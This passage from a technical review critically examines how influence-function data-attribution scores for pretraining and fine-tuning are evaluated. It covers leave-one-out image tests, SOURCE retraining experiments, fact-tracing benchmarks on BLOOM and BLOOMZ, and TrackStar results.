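Multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes neither the LDS nor the Pearson correlation. This is a serious limitation for two-stage scores, because neither measure can reveal a wrong overall factor, such as the $\alpha$ that Bao and colleagues drop, or show whether an error came mainly from pretraining or from fine-tuning. The slope of measured against predicted changes would help, because it should be 1 if the predictions have the right size.

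In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the whole data mixture as different interventions, and argue that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. A good LDS alone is therefore not enough to support a decision to delete one suspicious document.

### Removing single pretraining images

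Chen and colleagues used two image datasets to test the effect of removing a single pretraining image. On CIFAR-10, they pretrained a convolutional network to tell birds from frogs, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the other eight classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they pretrained on 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on 5,000 images of 4 to 9. After each removal, they updated the models for both stages and compared the change in loss with the image's influence scores, summed over the whole fine-tuning test set.

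According to the paper's appendix, updating the models meant continuing to train them from their original weights for a limited number of steps, rather than restarting from random weights.

| Dataset | Shared layers during fine-tuning | Further pretraining steps | Further fine-tuning steps | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Frozen | 100 | 100 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.62 |
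| CIFAR-10 | Updated | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and its square is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The scores account for about 22%, 38% and 16% of the variation in the three tests. Chen and colleagues call these correlations strong, and note that the correlation of about 0.8 in Koh and Liang's experiments was for a single model and a single dataset. A lower correlation is reasonable for a two-stage score, but with this much variation unaccounted for, the order of individual images is still very uncertain.

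(The last row also corrects a description by Bao and colleagues, who say that the earlier work covers only fine-tuning with a frozen encoder. That is true of its language experiment but not of its image tests.)

#### Why this tests a local response

Pretraining had already adapted the original weights to the removed image. Continuing to train without the image shows how far the network moves from those weights. Training from scratch might instead reach a different minimum, where the image could matter more or less.

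The amount of further training also differed a lot between the two datasets. With a batch size of 512, 100 steps on MNIST amount to about two passes over the pretraining images and ten over the fine-tuning images. The CIFAR-10 runs were much longer, with about 77 passes over the pretraining data, then about 77 over the fine-tuning data in the frozen case and 26 in the updated case.

A short continuation of training mostly measures the response in directions of high curvature. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps complete almost all of the response along a direction with curvature 1, but only about 10% along one with curvature 0.01. After 6,000 steps, the response is nearly complete at curvature 0.01 but only about 6% complete at curvature 0.0001. The experiments used the Adam optimizer, so these percentages are only illustrative.

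In the MNIST test, if the damping of 0.01 was applied to the squared Hessian, it removed most of the contribution of flat directions to the score, and the 100 further training steps would barely have moved the weights along them. The correlation of 0.47 is therefore little evidence about flat directions, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found important for predicting the results of retraining from scratch.

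If continued training lowers the loss by the same amount after every removal, the Pearson correlation doesn't change, but if the amount varies with the batch order, it adds noise and lowers the correlation. The appendix mentions neither a control run with nothing removed nor repeated runs with different seeds. It's therefore unclear whether a correlation of 0.40 reflects mediocre scores or better scores compared against noisy measurements.

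#### What the correlations can say about each stage

To test whether the inverse Hessians were worth computing, Chen and colleagues replaced all of them with identity matrices in the MNIST test. The correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.17, so curvature clearly helped there. But because they changed both stages at once, the comparison doesn't show whether the pretraining curvature, the fine-tuning curvature or the combination was responsible.

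The updated CIFAR-10 test is the only one of the three that involves the proximity penalty. In the appendix, $\alpha$ appears only in connection with the score, so the fine-tuning runs presumably had no penalty. If so, the test compares the penalized formula with ordinary fine-tuning, which is the comparison a developer would care about. The test would be much more informative alongside a version with $J$ set to the identity matrix. If that version also reached 0.40, the penalty would have added nothing, and the result would be due to the pretraining half of the score.

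Summing over the test set makes the task easier by averaging out some of the noise in individual losses. It also makes it harder because real effects can cancel out. For example, an image that helps with trucks and hurts with cats may have a total near zero. The tests cover only aggregate performance, so they don't show how well a score explains one particular mistake.

Chen and colleagues show two such mistakes, each alongside the pretraining image with the largest positive score. The network classified a handwritten 5 as a 6, and the top-scoring image is a 2. It also classified a car as a cat, and the top-scoring image is a bird, with a score of 1,060.9. They describe both pretraining images as low in quality and easy even for people to misclassify. With $N=10{,}000$, the predicted effect of removing the bird is a drop of about 0.11 in the loss on the car. Retraining without the bird would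 have been an easy way to check this, but the paper doesn't report doing so for this pair.

### Cleaning the pretraining data

If pretraining images with large positive scores hurt the fine-tuned model, removing them should improve it. Chen and colleagues removed the 10% of CIFAR-10 pretraining images with the highest scores, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose from 58.15% to 58.36%. When they removed a random 10% instead, accuracy was 58.08%.

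The test set has 8,000 images in the eight fine-tuning classes. If the accuracy covers all of them, the improvement is about 17 images, and the difference from random removal is about 22. Chance could easily account for either. Suppose one run is right and the other wrong on just 5% of the test set, or 400 images. If each of these images is equally likely to favor either run, the difference in correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400}=20$ images. The paper reports one accuracy for each condition and no spread over seeds.

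Another problem is that the images to delete were chosen by summing scores over the fine-tuning test set, and accuracy seems to have been measured on the same set. This gives an advantage to any method that uses the test labels to choose what to delete, even if the improvement would not carry over to new images. The scores are also based on loss, but the experiment measures accuracy, and a lower average loss need not mean more correct answers.

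Li and colleagues ran a cleaning test that was much easier to interpret and had a single training stage. They gave 20% of their CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and computed the scores on 5,000 trusted images separate from the test set. They then removed the 10% of training images ranked most harmful and retrained from scratch with three different seeds. With TracIn, a method that sums gradient products over checkpoints saved during training, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when the scores measured the correct class's raw output, but by only 1.06 points when they measured loss. Removing images at random lowered accuracy.

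These gains are larger partly because the data contained thousands of known errors. The bird and frog data had ordinary labels, so even with perfect scores there might have been little to remove. The 0.21-point gain is therefore almost no evidence for the two-stage scores, and no evidence against them.

Deleting the documents with the highest influence scores can work poorly even when the scores are accurate. In an experiment by Coalson and others, described by Matlin and colleagues, removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxic output from a 160-million-parameter language model by at most 10%. Suppressing short passages instead of whole documents reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, in models of up to a billion parameters. Removing a whole document also removes any useful text it contains.

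### Scores for similar tasks and larger fine-tuning sets

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues compared only the size of the scores. They froze the shared layers of the network pretrained on birds and frogs, then fine-tuned it either on birds and frogs again or on cars and deer. The average absolute score was 0.055 for the repeated task and 0.025 for the new one. They conclude that pretraining data matter more when the tasks are similar.

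That may well be true, but these numbers come from the formula, not from retraining. A score also grows with the query gradients, which depend on how well the fine-tuned model fits its test images, and with the inverse curvature of the new head. Either could differ between the two tasks. Testing the conclusion would require removing the same pretraining images, retraining, and comparing the actual changes in loss on both tasks.

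The same applies to the drop in the average score from 0.22 to 0.15 after they tripled the fine-tuning data and steps. If the longer run produced a better model with smaller gradients on the test set, the scores could have shrunk even if $J$ didn't change.

The units are also unclear. These averages are for scores summed over all test images, yet they are below 1, while the single score for the bird and the car is above 1,000. Cancellation in the sums and picking the largest score could explain some of the gap, but it is so wide that the paper probably uses different scalings in different places.

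### The reviewers' objections

Three of the four reviewers at NeurIPS, which published Chen and colleagues' paper, considered the experiments weak or limited. One called the datasets simplified and suggested testing the method on mislabeled images in ImageNet, a far larger collection. This reviewer still considered the paper marginal after reading Chen and colleagues' reply. Another found the transfer tasks artificial and perhaps too easy. The meta-reviewer agreed that the experiments were limited and that the method required a lot of computation, but recommended the paper because the problem was new and interesting.

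One defense of the small-scale tests, which a third reviewer accepted, is that larger ones would take too much computation. A leave-one-out test needs a separate two-stage run for every example, so it is feasible only with small models. This explains the choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that the results would hold at a larger scale.

The lack of simple baselines is harder to excuse, because they would have taken almost no extra computation. One reviewer suggested ranking pretraining images by the model's loss or uncertainty on them, and noted that correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 might not beat such a ranking. The test with identity matrices partly addresses this, since it is a baseline without curvature and did much worse, but it doesn't show that the method beats the suggested ranking. An image with a high pretraining loss often has a large gradient, so removing it may have a large effect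 whatever the fine-tuning task is. If most such images are harmful, a ranking by loss would find them without using the fine-tuning task.

The remaining reviewer found the experiments convincing but asked whether deleting a few problematic examples is enough, and how much it might harm other tasks. Single-task tests can't measure that harm. In principle, one could compute scores for several fine-tuned models and delete only the images that look harmful for all of them, but each model's scores would have their own errors.

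### Retraining two stages from scratch

Bae and colleagues ran a stronger test with SOURCE, their method, which replaces individual training steps with averages over segments of training. They trained models in two stages with new random choices each time and attributed the final model's behavior to data from the first stage only.

In one task, a three-layer network was trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The other task used PACS, which contains pictures of the same kinds of object in different styles. A ResNet-50 network was trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 on art paintings. The queries were test images from the second stage. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained before the experiment, so its training had three stages, but the test did not attribute anything to the initial pretraining.

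For each task, they trained 2,000 models, using 20 seeds for each of 100 random half-size subsets. They compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC, and representation similarity, which compares the network's internal features for two images. They pooled both datasets for TRAK and influence functions, which cannot separate the stages.

SOURCE had the highest LDS on both tasks. In the tests on two-stage and unconverged models, SOURCE scores from a single trained model typically beat the other methods' combined scores from ten models. These tests improve on the correlations of Chen and colleagues by restarting training instead of continuing it, and by using several seeds to reduce noise.

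They also tested whether removing the top-ranked examples could change a prediction. They chose 100 test images that models trained with five different seeds all classified correctly. For each image, they removed the training examples ranked as most supportive of the correct answer, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the models now got the image wrong on average. On the rotated digits, removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE led to more errors than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. The published version, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, shows removals of up to about 2,000 examples for this task, compared with 300 for the single-stage image tests. Because the test removes examples in groups large enough to flip the answer, it can support the ranking at the top of the list but doesn't isolate the effect of any one example.

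The comparison favors SOURCE because its strongest competitors assume pooled data, which is wrong for sequential training. None was a two-stage influence function with a proximity penalty, so the results show the advantage of treating the stages separately but not which $J$ is best. HYDRA, a method that ignores the Hessian when carrying a shift through later steps, would have been a useful comparison because it amounts to setting $J$ to the identity. Bae and colleagues tried HYDRA only on FashionMNIST, where they found that an accurate Hessian mattered, and left it out elsewhere because of the computation it requires.

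The tasks are also mild versions of fine-tuning. The set of labels stays the same, so the second stage needs no new head. A 30-degree rotation lies between two of the first-stage angles, so the earlier digits probably remain useful.

### More recent retraining tests

Many newer studies retrain language models but often leave the first stage fixed. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) evaluates scores for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text using 100 random halves of the fine-tuning data. It also ranks blocks of text by influence and fine-tunes again, always starting from the same pretrained weights. These experiments test scores for fine-tuning data well, but they do not involve $J$ because pretraining does not change. Lee and colleagues' tests on a second training phase have the same limitation, since they score only data from that phase.

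A closer match comes from reinforcement learning, where *RL-IF* (2026) trains simulated robots in two consecutive rounds, removes random subsets of the recorded experience, and averages over 32 retraining runs per subset. After each removal, the updated policy generates new experience for later training, so the test includes the removal's effect on later data, which a test with fixed data would miss. The method's scores predicted the changes in loss substantially better than TracIn or random scores did. However, both rounds have the same kind of objective, so the experiment does not test the move from pretraining to a different task.

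Such a test seems feasible for small language models. Sindlinger and colleagues already pretrain GPT-2-type models repeatedly on controlled splits of the data. One could fine-tune each of those models on the same task, with several seeds, to measure how pretraining data affects the fine-tuned model. One could then compare the different choices of $J$ on the same runs.

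## Tests on language models without retraining

Few groups can afford to pretrain a large language model twice, so researchers need a way to judge influence scores without retraining. A common one is to check whether the top-ranked texts look like the source of the model's answer. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) turned this check into a benchmark task called fact tracing. An attribution method ranks training texts by their influence on the answer to a factual question, and it does well if texts that state the fact rank near the top.

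The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For a set of questions $Q$,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q},$$

where $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the highest-ranked text that states the fact. Suppose four sentences in a corpus state where a certain painter was born, and a method ranks them 2nd, 5th, 14th and 40th. The reciprocal rank for this question is 1/2. If the first supporting texts for two other questions come 1st and 20th, the MRR for all three is $(0.5+1+0.05)/3\approx0.52$.

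Recall at 10 is the share of a question's supporting texts that rank in the top ten. For the question about the painter, it is two out of four. Some papers instead report the share of questions with at least one supporting text in the top ten, and under that definition the painter question counts as a full success.

Akyürek and colleagues also tried to make sure that the supporting texts had taught the model the facts. They found facts that the pretrained model mT5 got wrong, fine-tuned it on sentences that state them, and kept the questions it could answer only afterward. On these real facts, the best gradient-based method had an MRR of 0.62. BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, reached 0.78 without using the model. On made-up facts about entities such as "entity-3300", the gradient-based method scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Saturation may explain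 part of the difference. If a model already predicts a fact well, the gradients are close to zero and contain little information about where it learned the fact.

### The BLOOM and BLOOMZ experiment

Bao and colleagues adapted this benchmark to test their two-stage score without teaching the models any new facts. They used two existing models, BLOOM-560m and its fine-tuned version BLOOMZ-560m. They took fill-in-the-blank sentences from LAMA, a collection of facts, and rewrote them as questions such as "Where was X born?" They used sentences from T-REx, a dataset that labels the facts stated in summaries of Wikipedia articles, as stand-ins for pretraining texts. They ran three trials with 200 questions each.

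For each question, the methods ranked only a small set of candidates. It contained every sentence that states the fact, the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones. Three of the methods use gradients, but they compute them on different models:

| Method | Gradient of the candidate | Gradient of the query | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage score | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Both models |
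| Single-stage score | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
| Gradient dot product | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | None |

The single-stage score is the shortcut formula evaluated at the fine-tuned checkpoint. The other two methods were BM25 and representation similarity.

The multi-stage score had the highest MRR and recall at 10 when damping was $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, but the three gradient-based methods differed little at $10^{-4}$. Bao and colleagues plot the results instead of tabulating them, and say even the best are far from perfect retrieval.

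This is some evidence that the two-stage formula finds relevant texts better than the shortcut does. It doesn't show that the way the formula models fine-tuning is responsible, because the multi-stage score also differs from the single-stage score in where it takes the candidate's gradient and in its use of the pretraining curvature. As with the retraining test on CIFAR-10, a version with $J$ set to the identity would show whether the proximity penalty contributed anything.

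#### Almost no link between the stages

Bao and colleagues merge $\alpha$ into the fine-tuning damping, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed the damping constant. With damping of $10^{-8}$, the penalty is therefore extremely weak. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $10^{-5}$, about 91% of a pretraining shift survives fine-tuning at $\alpha=10^{-4}$, 9% at $10^{-6}$ and 0.1% at $10^{-8}$. The method thus does best at settings where, according to its own formula, fine-tuning removes nearly all of a pretraining shift in such directions.

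The ranking doesn't show this because it leaves out the $\alpha$ in front of the inverse. The improvement may have little to do with $\alpha$, and a simpler explanation is that less damping distorts the curvature less. One could also argue for a tiny $\alpha$ on the grounds that the relevant directions are almost exactly flat, since the shift survives there. Varying $\alpha$ while keeping the other damping fixed would help tell these explanations apart.

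#### Stand-ins for the pretraining data

The T-REx sentences are a reasonable substitute only if BLOOM's pretraining data contained the same facts. Bao and colleagues checked this by searching for the tested entities in the English Wikipedia part of that data. They found 77.94% of all 31,180 entities and 96.81% of the 2,288 that serve as answers, which implies about 76% coverage of the rest, mostly the subjects of the questions. Finding both a question's subject and its answer doesn't establish that any pretraining text connects them, though for Wikipedia articles it is often likely. The model may also have learned the fact from another website, whose text isn't among the candidates.

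Many of the questions were also too hard for the models. The correct answer was among BLOOMZ's top three for 45.85% of the questions, compared with 5.08% for BLOOM. On the original Wikipedia sentences with the answer blanked out, the two models scored about the same (26.27% and 25.48%), so Bao and colleagues plausibly conclude that fine-tuning mainly helped the model answer questions rather than learn facts. But they don't mention restricting the test to questions that BLOOMZ got right. For more than half of the questions, the influence scores may explain the small probability of an answer that the model would not have given.

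The small candidate sets also make the task easier. A method that ranks the right sentence above 99% of the others would put it about 4th among 300 sentences, but about 196,000th among 19.6 million. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that TRAK's MRR fell from 0.401 with about 300 distractors per question to 0.001 with all 19.6 million T-REx sentences.

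The small candidate sets always include BM25's top results, so BM25 scores nearly the same on them as it would on the full collection. Akyürek and colleagues note that a method that loses to BM25 on these sets must therefore also lose on the full collection. The multi-stage score beat BM25 on the small sets, but it might still lose in a full search.

### Stating a fact and causing an answer

The fact-tracing benchmark checks whether a method retrieves texts that express a fact, although *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to generate it. Even a perfect result therefore wouldn't show that the method's scores predict the effects of removing texts.

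Chang and colleagues tested whether these are the same texts. They pretrained a language model with eight billion parameters on C4, which contains 365 million web texts, and asked it about 5,415 facts. They ranked the texts for each question with BM25 and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, which includes an approximate curvature correction and scales all gradients to the same length. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table shows averages over the top ten texts for each question.

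| Source of the texts | MRR, T-REx | Rise in probability, T-REx | MRR, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but training on the texts TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's texts also had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact. On this evidence, ranking methods by MRR can reverse the order given by their effect on the model.

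The extra training step is an imperfect substitute for retraining. It measures the effect of training an already trained model on a text once more, which favors methods based on gradients at the final checkpoint. It doesn't measure the effect of leaving the text out from the start. In Li and colleagues' tests with a linear classifier, rankings by these two effects were almost uncorrelated.

Sindlinger and colleagues found more direct support for the same distinction by retraining. They pretrained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that support certain facts. For each fact, they removed every sentence that named both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named only that entity.

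Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The full model knew about 660 of the facts. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or about 40%, but it also got some right that the full model had missed. On a smaller set of 601 facts from a different corpus, it lost 52 of the roughly 113 that the full model knew. So the supporting sentences mattered for many facts, but in both tests the filtered model still answered more than half of the known facts correctly without them. These shares are rough, because the filter may have missed some wordings of the removed facts and each comparison used only one random seed.

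A model can get a fact right without training on a text that states it, because it can guess from weaker clues. Chang and colleagues asked their model where Alemayehu Shumye had died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. It doesn't contain the answer, but it might strengthen an association between the name and Ethiopia. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of this may be noise, since very short sentences tended to get higher scores.

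A correct two-stage score could therefore do badly at fact tracing, while a score that only measures topical similarity could do well. But Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, which suggests that the texts that influence stronger models more often state the fact.

One could test both properties at once by putting made-up facts into a small model's pretraining data, fine-tuning the model to answer questions that don't involve those facts, and then asking it about the made-up facts. Because the names are invented, the model couldn't guess the answers from other texts. Repeating both stages without some of the planted texts would show which ones had taught the answers, and one could use the two-stage score to predict these results before the retraining.

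### Individual examples

Bao and colleagues also applied their method to dolly-v2-3b, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. When they asked where fortune cookies originated, it answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence on this answer was the one on fortune cookies, which calls them "not a tradition in China" and traces them to Japan.

The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly supports. One possible explanation is that the article repeatedly mentions fortune cookies together with Chinese restaurants, and the model learned that association better than the actual history. Another is that the score mainly reflects the shared topic, since the candidates were all documents similar to the query.

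In their tests, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a text's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. The same method could compare the article's influence on "China" with its influence on "Japan" in the fortune cookie example. If more weight on the article lowered the loss on "Japan" more than the loss on "China", the article would have made the model's mistake less likely relative to the correct answer, despite its high rank. Training the model on the article for one more step would quickly check the same effect.

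In a second case, Bao and colleagues prompted the model for a toxic comment about Asians, and it produced a dehumanizing one. The top-ranked pretraining text was a joke dictionary entry about Asian food and a "Chopstick Mafia". The entry has the same subject and a hostile tone, but it doesn't contain the model's claim. It may have been one of many texts that contributed to such an answer, or it may just be the closest match among the candidates.

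The language examples in Chen and colleagues' paper are harder to interpret. The researchers scored 1,000 random sentences from ELMo's pretraining data for three of the debate tweets. For a tweet about creating jobs, the highest-scoring sentence was about economic reports and consumer sentiment. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts, the top sentence was about Gordon Brown's proposal to hand over security control in five provinces. For a joke about a "Kryptonian science council", it was about mobile courts.

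The connection in the first pair is easy to see, and the one in the second takes some effort to find, since both involve politicians. The third pair has no obvious shared topic, but that isn't evidence that the score is wrong, because a sentence can affect a classifier by changing how ELMo represents ordinary words or grammar.

The sample is also too small to find the most influential sentences in the corpus. On average, about 30,000 of the 30 million sentences would score higher than the top sentence in a random sample of 1,000. The largest score shown is 0.0841, so if the scores follow the paper's definition, removing that sentence should change the tweet's loss by about $3\times10^{-9}$. No retraining test could distinguish such a small effect from training noise, and Chen and colleagues did not attempt one.

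Examples like these can reveal an obvious malfunction, such as the same irrelevant document appearing for every query, and suggest texts to test. But they can't establish influence, because a reader can usually think of a reason why the top text might have mattered.

### Larger models and missing comparisons

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that SOURCE suits training in several stages, but they say they did not compare their score with it because no implementation was available. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out SOURCE and MAGIC because these methods scale poorly to many queries. The fact-tracing results therefore don't show whether the proximity penalty ranks pretraining texts better than an approximation based on the actual fine-tuning run.

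Single-stage methods have been used on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and others that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the facts ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches a model's complete training data, including pretraining and later stages, for exact matches with the model's output. It returns results in real time for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. The system doesn't estimate influence, and a matching passage need not have caused the output. But this kind of search can supply candidate passages from every training stage for estimating influence, whereas Bao and colleagues had to use T-REx sentences in place of BLOOM's actual pretraining texts.
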